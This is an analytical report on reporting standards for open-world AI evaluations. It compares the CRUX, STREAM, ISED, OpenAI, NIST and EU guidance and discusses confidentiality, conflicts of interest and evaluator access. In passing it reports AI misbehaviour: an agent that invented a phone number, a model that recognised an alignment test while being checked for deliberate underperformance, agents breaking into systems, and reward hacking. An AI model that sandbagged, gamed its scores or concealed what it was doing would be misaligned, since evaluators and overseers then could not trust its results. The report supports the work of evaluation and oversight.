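| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would falsify it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

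The number of items and the agreement between graders mean little when there is only one task. The questions about interpretation suit open-world evaluations much better, because the results depend heavily on how the evaluators read a single run. In the invented street-party case, a falsification condition might be: "We would withdraw the claim that this configuration can complete an application if the logs showed that it had copied a resident's finished form." A baseline is also useful here, because readers can better interpret the 45 minutes the CRUX agent took to build and submit its app if the report also gives the time an experienced developer would need.

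McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could answer all of its questions well even if the benchmark is poor.

### Canada's minimum elements

ISED, Canada's industry department, addresses a wider audience. Its proposals are for every kind of evaluator, including developers, government agencies and independent researchers, and they are not limited to automated tests. They come in a blog post and bind nobody. ISED wants every evaluation report to include at least:

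- the purpose of the evaluation and the context of use that it applies to
- the method, including what the evaluators measured and how
- the model or system tested, with its settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

According to the post, if a model did the grading, for example, the report should include that model's version, its prompt and how far people checked its verdicts. ISED also thinks how much to disclose should depend on the system's risks and possible impact, so a test of a breathing app would need less disclosure than a test of cyberattacks.

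The last item, conflicts of interest, is missing from both the six CRUX recommendations and STREAM's summary checklist, although open-world evaluations often depend on the judgment of a few people. In the shadow evaluation of AI research, the reviewers who rejected the agents' papers were also co-authors of the evaluation, which readers know only because the team chose to disclose it.

ISED's advice on confidence intervals is harder to apply. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. ISED explains this as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with a different set of similar questions. An evaluator who used only one task has no set of questions from which to estimate that range. An interval calculated from repeated runs of the task would describe only the agent's success at that task, and readers could easily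 mistake it for the kind ISED describes.

### OpenAI's playbook

In May 2026, OpenAI published advice for outside organisations that test its models and those of other developers. It asks evaluators to begin by saying which of three claims they want to support, because each needs a different scaffold:

| Claim | Suitable scaffold |
|---|---|
| The system can do a task under favourable conditions | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably build |
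| One system does better than another | The same setup, or the same fixed set of setups, for both |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest setup that the attacker in question could plausibly use |

Open-world evaluators usually make the first kind of claim, so the first row applies to them. OpenAI treats an avoidable failure to draw out a capability as a measurement error. If a system is still improving when the budget runs out, the report should present the result as a lower bound. In one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

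OpenAI wants standards for outside evaluations to require six kinds of detail, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim
- the content of the test
- the system, including its reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards
- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost per success where that applies
- the methods of elicitation
- the checks for anything that could distort the result, such as reward hacking, refusals, leaked answers or deliberate underperformance

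The last item can give readers a reason, not visible in the scores, to doubt a reassuring result. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these cases its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

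OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. Strong elicitation makes a model look more dangerous in a cyberattack test, which is awkward for the company, but more capable in a reasoning test, which helps sell the model. OpenAI also asks evaluators to include at least a baseline run in Codex, its own scaffold. It argues that people are likely to use the models that way, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much of a model's ability a bare interface can hide. An evaluator who follows this advice should still report that the developer recommended the scaffold.

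The playbook has no item for human help during a run. It also doesn't specify how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, so it offers little guidance on a finding such as the phone number the CRUX agent invented.

### What the four lists cover

The table compares the six CRUX recommendations, STREAM's summary checklist, ISED's post and OpenAI's playbook. "Partly" means a list covers some of the information an open-world report needs under that heading.

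| | CRUX | STREAM | ISED | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly: the construct, but not the configuration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiers | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: the scoring method and whether the agent exploited it |
| Constraints | Partly: the budget | Partly: safeguards and elicitation | Partly: settings and prompts | Yes |
| Interventions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uncertainty | Partly: success relative to cost | Yes | Yes | Partly: attempts and lower bounds |
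| Failures | Yes, through the logs | No | No | Partly: those that distort the score |
| Cost | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only the CRUX recommendations cover interventions, and only they treat the agent's failures as worth reporting for their own sake. They are also the only list that omits verifiers. To cover all seven rows, an evaluator could take interventions, failures and cost from CRUX; scope, verifiers and uncertainty from STREAM or ISED; and constraints from OpenAI.

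### Official guidance on automated tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until 31 March. The draft comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government. Its guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft applies to agents as well as language models, but it covers only automated benchmarks. CAISI expects to write separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

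CAISI also has a template for evaluation reports. ISED points to it as an example and expects such templates to become more common, but wants them to stay flexible.

Under the first two practices in the AI 800-2 draft, evaluators define their objectives and choose benchmarks to match. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft from Princeton researchers, argues that accuracy alone is not enough as an objective, which bears directly on long agent runs. It asks NIST to make reliability a separate objective and points out that an earlier NIST framework already treats "Valid and Reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. If NIST agrees, evaluators will have more reason to report how much repeated runs differ.

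*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, published it in July 2026. UK AISI describes it as the network's first best practice document. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it expressly excludes agent evaluations and "the emerging field of open-world evaluations", for which it refers readers to Kapoor and colleagues. When it was published, it still linked to the initial draft of AI 800-2.

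The guide is still useful to open-world evaluators, particularly its advice on changes made before the main run. Evaluators who adjust prompts or scoring after seeing early results should document each change, why they made it and its effect. The CRUX paper omits this for its two dry runs. The guide's advice to define in advance what the test is meant to measure, and to say which parts of that the test leaves out, also applies to a single long task.

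Other parts don't carry over because they assume many items or repeatable conditions:

- Evaluators should compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. With one product to judge, there is nothing to sample from, so someone has to examine the product itself.
- They should choose enough varied items for the statistics to detect a difference. An open-world evaluator can't do this with one task, and can only explain why that task is informative.
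- They can keep questions private so that models don't train on them. An agent that works on the open internet leaves traces, and anyone can read Apple's submission rules.
- They should apply the same scoring to every model. An outside institution may change its standards between two runs without telling anyone.

NIST's AI 800-3, on statistics, has the same limit. It shows that generalised linear mixed models, which can separate differences between questions from differences between AI models, often give more precise estimates of uncertainty. NIST demonstrates them on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, whereas one run of one task provides almost no data for such a method.

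Two other NIST projects may prove more relevant. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft AI 200-2 gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that one of the consortium's six groups will write standard templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests. It is unclear from that description whether the templates will have a place to record human help.

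Federal guidance now covers side effects too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices from NIST and two US security agencies for handling incidents during training and evaluation. They apply when an agent undermines the operator's rules or safeguards without being instructed to, and they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For example, developers should confirm that they have contained an incident before agents resume work, and they should notify the government. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its old logs are the kind of incident the practices are meant for. An invented phone number probably isn't, so evaluators still have to decide how to report lesser misconduct.

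### A precedent from medicine

Medical researchers faced a similar problem when AI systems moved from stored data to real clinics. A program that reads scans accurately in a laboratory may be little help to a busy doctor who misunderstands or ignores its output. Gringras and Salahshoor list several reporting guidelines for medical AI, each for a different kind of study. DECIDE-AI, which Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, is the closest to open-world evaluation. It covers early, small-scale studies of AI systems that support doctors' decisions in live use.

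DECIDE-AI has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Three of its concerns correspond closely to what an open-world report needs:

- Users: who they were, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and how often they departed from the system's advice. In an open-world evaluation, the equivalent is the record of who helped the agent and what they contributed.
- Errors: how the researchers defined and looked for significant errors, and what they found. For each error, the report should give its rate, apparent cause, possible effect on patients and whether anyone could correct it. Errors by the system, the supporting equipment and the users all count.
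- Setting: where the study took place, how the system fitted into the clinic's routine, and who made the final decision. Researchers should also report changes to the system during the study, with their timing and reasons.

These items would have improved several of the reports discussed earlier. Anthropic changed Claudius's models, tools and prompts throughout the second phase of Project Vend. A dated list of those changes, with the shop's results before and after each, would have helped readers judge which ones mattered.

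The comparison with medicine has limits. A clinical study has an ethics committee and a defined group of patients, whereas an agent on the internet may affect people nobody thought of in advance. Medical journals can ask for a completed checklist before they accept a paper, but many open-world evaluations appear on company blogs, where no journal editor can require one. Even in medicine, the existence of a guideline doesn't show that researchers follow it.

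Medicine does have a reporting guideline suited to early studies, DECIDE-AI. It recommends that a small first study report the information people need to decide whether a larger trial is worthwhile and how to make it safe. The study doesn't have to prove that the system improves patients' health. An open-world evaluation that serves as an early warning has much the same role as such a study.

### What the law requires

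The EU, California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. These laws put duties on the models' developers, so they don't require outside evaluators such as CRUX to report anything. They also mainly cover severe risks, which don't include publishing a breathing app.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how they tested their models and what the results were, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce those risks. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

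Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model in the EU. The report describes the company's evaluations and their results, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample can be the record of a whole run, so the Code comes fairly close to requiring logs. Signatories must also include any available reports from independent evaluators who took part, so outside reports can reach the regulator. The public may get only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

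The Code's requirements for the tests themselves suit benchmarks better than open-world evaluations. Its Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluators set out to test and not a flaw in the setup. External validity means that the result holds under real conditions. Open-world evaluations are strongest on external validity and weakest on reproducibility. A developer could use an open-world run to support its other evidence, but would find it hard to meet all three requirements with that run alone.

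California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't specify which test conditions the summaries must include, so a developer could comply without naming the scaffold, the budget or the verifier.

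New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure. Before signing the act that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act will require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

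### Should there be a fixed template?

One reason for a common template is that voluntary reporting works badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that reports on outside audits vary widely in format and substance, even when they come from the same developer. System cards often mention outside evaluators only in passing and say little about their methods. By some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined over time.

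McCaslin and colleagues add a practical argument for templates. Developers test new models in a hurry before a release, often with several internal teams and outside groups at once, and people forget things under that pressure. A template lists what they have to include. It also helps readers, who can see that a field is empty but may not notice that an essay omits the number of runs.

ISED, however, warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. A developer can fill in every field of a template with something true but useless, such as "human oversight: yes". A template may also steer attention towards whatever it has a field for. If the CRUX team had only filled in a form with boxes for success, cost and interventions, the report might have left out the invented phone number. The international network sees a similar danger in automated scoring, which can draw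 evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

Kapoor and colleagues have a deeper objection to standardisation, though it concerns tests more than reports. They think it is partly why benchmarks don't measure the most advanced capabilities well, so they accept less of it in exchange for more realistic tasks. A reporting template written in 2026 could also reflect the evaluations that existed then, most of which involved software, and might omit what matters when an agent runs a laboratory or hires staff.

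A template that standardises the questions, but not the tests or answers, would resolve much of this disagreement. Evaluators can always report how many runs there were, who intervened and what the runs cost, even if one agent built a compiler and another ran a shop. Readers could then see whether two evaluators meant the same thing by "without human help", which most published reports don't let them do today. The two results still wouldn't be comparable, and supporters of templates shouldn't promise that they would be.

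Box-ticking is a more serious problem, because no choice of questions prevents it. STREAM tries to limit it by giving a model answer for each criterion, so that readers can see how far a vague answer falls short. Evaluators can also attach evidence to each entry, such as the passage of the log that shows an intervention. A form should also leave room for evaluators to describe the run in their own words, since the most important finding may be one that no question covers.

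The risk of standardizing a young method too early seems manageable if the template is short, has a version number and changes as evaluators learn. STREAM is labelled version 1 for this reason. Gringras and Salahshoor would like existing guidelines for each kind of study to absorb their checklist, VERSIO-AI, so that it stands alone only where no guideline exists. Similarly, for open-world evaluations, a few questions on interventions, side effects and the setting would probably reach more evaluators as part of the templates that NIST's consortium is preparing than as another separate standard.

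## What may be withheld, and who can check it?

Evaluators can all use the same template, but publishing some complete answers would do harm. The main reasons for withholding material are dangerous detail, the risk of test material leaking into training data, the privacy of people who appear in the logs, and commercial interest. Each can justify withholding some material, but none justifies omitting the number of runs or how often people helped the system.

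### Four reasons for secrecy

The strongest reason to withhold material is the risk of misuse. A log in which an agent breaks into a computer network could serve as instructions for an attacker. ISED would let evaluators share such material only with vetted recipients who need it, such as the model's developer or a government institute. Everyone else can still learn how the evaluators built and validated the test, and perhaps see an invented example. Only the harmful detail has to stay secret, since a statement that the agent completed eight of twelve steps helps an attacker far less than the commands it used.

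Evaluators may also withhold test questions to keep them out of training data. ISED suggests holding back a large share of a benchmark, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators can then compare scores on the public and secret questions to look for leaks. This reason is weaker for an open-world task that nobody plans to reuse. If secrecy is needed only temporarily, evaluators can name the event that will end it, as the shadow evaluation's team did with its TabPFN logs.

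Privacy isn't on ISED's list of reasons to withhold material, but it matters a great deal in open-world tests, where an agent may write to strangers who never agreed to take part. Removing names may not be enough, since an unusual request or the date of a complaint can identify someone. Evaluators can still report how many people the agent contacted and what kinds of messages it sent, and they can quote those messages with personal details removed.

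Developers also want to protect information that competitors could use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details about computing power and training as examples. This reason needs the most scrutiny, because the company that invokes it also benefits when an embarrassing fact stays hidden. Navaie points out that drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. An AI developer could likewise keep its training methods secret and still publish the number of attempts, the budget and every intervention.

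A test from financial reporting helps with borderline cases. Allison-Hope and Wallace explain in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026) that information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope.) Evaluators who have to withhold a material fact should say so and make a weaker claim.

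### Who decides what to withhold

If evaluators alone decide what is too dangerous to publish, they can also hide what is merely embarrassing. Navaie proposes a committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study and an outside expert. For each restriction, they would record:

- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
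- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- how much they decided to disclose
- when they will reconsider

A public log would list the kinds of material withheld, the date of the next review and the committee members' names. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then review it. This would be far too much procedure for a breathing app, where one sentence is enough, such as "We removed two email addresses and a password from the log."

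### Layered disclosure

ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the result, but not details that would help with misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it. The developer still shouldn't automatically get everything, because some material, such as third parties' private messages, rarely helps with fixing a model.

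These layers determine who sees what, but not how much the public should believe when the evidence is secret. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose an answer for papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. Their rules would apply to papers claiming, for example, that an advanced model is safe enough to release or stays below a danger threshold.

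Authors would list each such claim with a scope statement. It would specify which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which components (such as scoring, monitoring and human escalation), and what uncertainty remains. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication creates no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version, and instructions for a rerun | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
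| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Everything to the reviewers, and a summary with reasons for the redactions to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim, and why nobody can review the evidence | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

Accepted papers would carry a label showing how far others could check them. The rule for the restricted tier is the most useful part of the proposal, because it lets authors withhold evidence but bars them from using that evidence to argue that a model is safe.

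The public tier fits open-world evaluations poorly because no instructions would let anyone rerun Apple's review. A sensible change would be to accept complete logs and the finished product instead.

### One example in three tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the tiers with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. It makes three claims:

- Public tier: after safety training, the model refuses 94% of a published set of harmful prompts, up from 71%.
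- Controlled tier: on 2,400 secret prompts, the model stays below a set threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Restricted tier: 90 days of monitoring in use showed no escalation in incidents.

Anyone can check the first claim. Confidential reviewers examine the second, with access to the prompts, the scoring rules and the result for each prompt. They accept it with three published caveats. The judging model's grades differed from those of most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors had not allowed for this when they compared the result with the threshold. The test used no agent scaffold, so it doesn't cover agents. Nobody tested whether the model's behaviour changed when it recognised the evaluation. The third claim stays in the paper as background.

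The example has a small error, since the authors say in their scope statement that nobody had estimated the judge's error rate. But it shows that confidential review can inform readers without revealing the prompts to them. In this case, they learn that the result doesn't apply to agents.

Anthropic could divide its review of its cybersecurity tests in the same way. The redacted transcript it promised belongs in the public tier, and outside reviewers could read the other transcripts in confidence. They could also search a sample of the remaining runs for break-ins that Anthropic missed.

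### Cost, delay and the choice of reviewers

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that confidential review takes 40 to 60 hours of expert time per paper, shared among five to seven reviewers. That may be enough to review 2,400 prompts, but a person could read only about 1% of a 100-million-token log in 60 hours, so reviewers of a long run would need scanners too.

Delay makes an early warning less valuable. The proposal would start with at most five confidential reviews per conference cycle, and a single reviewer could handle secret material that isn't hazardous. Evaluators could also publish at once, label the claim "not yet reviewed" and update the label later.

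Under the proposal, authors would not choose their own reviewers, because they might prefer lenient ones. Senior conference organisers would send each case to a suitable host, such as a government AI institute or METR. Reviewers would have to withdraw if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, had recent funding from the company, held a significant stake in it or had close family working there. These rules are sensible, but they don't mention reviewers whose employer needs the company's permission to test its next model. The pool of qualified people is also small, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that it partly overlaps with the labs.

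Companies could avoid a conference's requirements by publishing elsewhere. Readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to show the evidence even in confidence, but the conference can't attach a warning to a claim published on a company blog.

### Conflicts of interest

A developer that designs, runs and reports its own test can mislead readers without falsifying anything, because it controls every choice that could make its model look better, including the task, the number of attempts and which run to publish. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, contrasts AI with medicine, where drug companies must conduct trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. The drug companies still run the trials, so the comparison supports outside rules more than outside testers.

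Outside evaluators have conflicts of interest too. *Evaluating AI Capabilities*, from the advocacy newsletter Torchbearer Community, points out that they depend on AI companies for access, timing and the terms of confidentiality agreements. Researchers without an agreement may be in an even weaker position. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that companies can restrict the accounts they need for their research.

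An evaluator should therefore declare at least the following:

| Relationship | What to declare |
|---|---|
| Payment | Who paid, including in free credits, and any other business with the developer |
| Access | What the developer provided or refused, and whether it could withdraw access |
| Approval of the text | Whether the developer could change, delay or block the report, and what it asked to change |
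| Personal ties | Shares, recent jobs and joint papers |

Navaie also wants evaluators to disclose any special access that an independent replication team wouldn't have. A declaration can be short: "The developer gave us $500 in credits and read a draft. It asked us to remove one prompt, and we did."

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

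Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet those criteria and still have a valuable partnership to protect.

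On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the six team members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to its headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. These terms are better than those for METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed OpenAI's approval.

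In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the arrangement fulfils the White House accord. That may well be true despite the shortfall, because Altman had promised more than the accord asks for.

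Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Apollo says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning a model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the outcome, but its argument about timing is sound.

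Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title. An office and a company laptop let evaluators look, but readers also need to know what the evaluators examined and found. Even full access can't make up for weak methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about settings other than the ones tested. Embedded evaluators should therefore publish what they asked for, what they received and what they could not check, along with the evidence for each conclusion.

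### What each level of access allows

"Access" can mean anything from a chat window to a model's internal signals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, each of which includes the access given at the level below:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
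| AL1 | The model's answers and visible reasoning, versions without safeguards, basic information, and at least 20 working days | Whether there are obvious dangers, and whether refusals hide an ability |
| AL2 | Further training of the model, the probabilities behind its word choices, and detailed descriptions of the developer's tests | Whether stronger methods bring out more ability, and how well safeguards withstand attack |
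| AL3 | The model's internal signals, full internal test reports and transcripts, and more than 20 working days | Whether the developer's reported results match its records, and whether the model may be underperforming on purpose |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading developers. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest temporary accounts, secure rooms and records of who opened which file. In practice, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, which was probably enough to find only obvious problems.

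The visible reasoning available at AL1 is a primary means of detecting evaluation awareness, according to Apollo Research (2026). But it reveals only what a model puts into words, and Apollo expects more capable models to hide their awareness better.

Evaluators get transcripts of the developer's own tests only at AL3, but anyone checking a long open-world run needs them far more than the model's internal signals. Developers can solve this by combining levels, which Charnock and colleagues allow. An evaluator with AL1 access to the model and a complete set of transcripts could check most of the report's claims about interventions and failures.

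### Repeating, re-analysing and re-scoring

People often use "independently verified" for three different checks:

| Check | What it requires | What it can reveal | Possible for an open-world test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run | The same configuration, budget and setting | Whether the result recurs | Rarely, because a later run is usually a new test |
| Re-analysing the logs | Complete logs, public or under controlled access | Missed failures, unreported help and cheating | Yes, if the evaluators kept the logs |
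| Re-scoring the output | The finished product and the scoring criteria | Whether the verdict was right | Yes, if the product still exists |

Repeating a run requires the same model, so Charnock and colleagues ask developers to keep older versions available to evaluators. Even with the same model, a repeat might fail only because the task has become harder.

Re-scoring is often the easiest check to run. Programmers re-scored the output of Anthropic's compiler when they tried to compile "hello world" with it, and they needed no access to the model. Mathematical proofs suit this check particularly well. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who heads the company Axiomatic AI, cites new results from an OpenAI system whose proofs others could check independently. But a correct proof doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether a mathematician supplied the main idea.

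Reviewers can answer such questions only from the logs, which the developer usually holds. To guard against later changes, evaluators can compute a digest of the log when the run ends and publish the digest at once, even if the log has to stay secret. Navaie lists such digests among the safeguards against gaming. A reviewer who later receives the log can compute the digest again, and any difference would show that someone had altered the file. A matching digest doesn't prove that the original log was complete, so a reviewer should also compare the log with records the evaluators don't control, such as the model provider's bills or Apple's emails.
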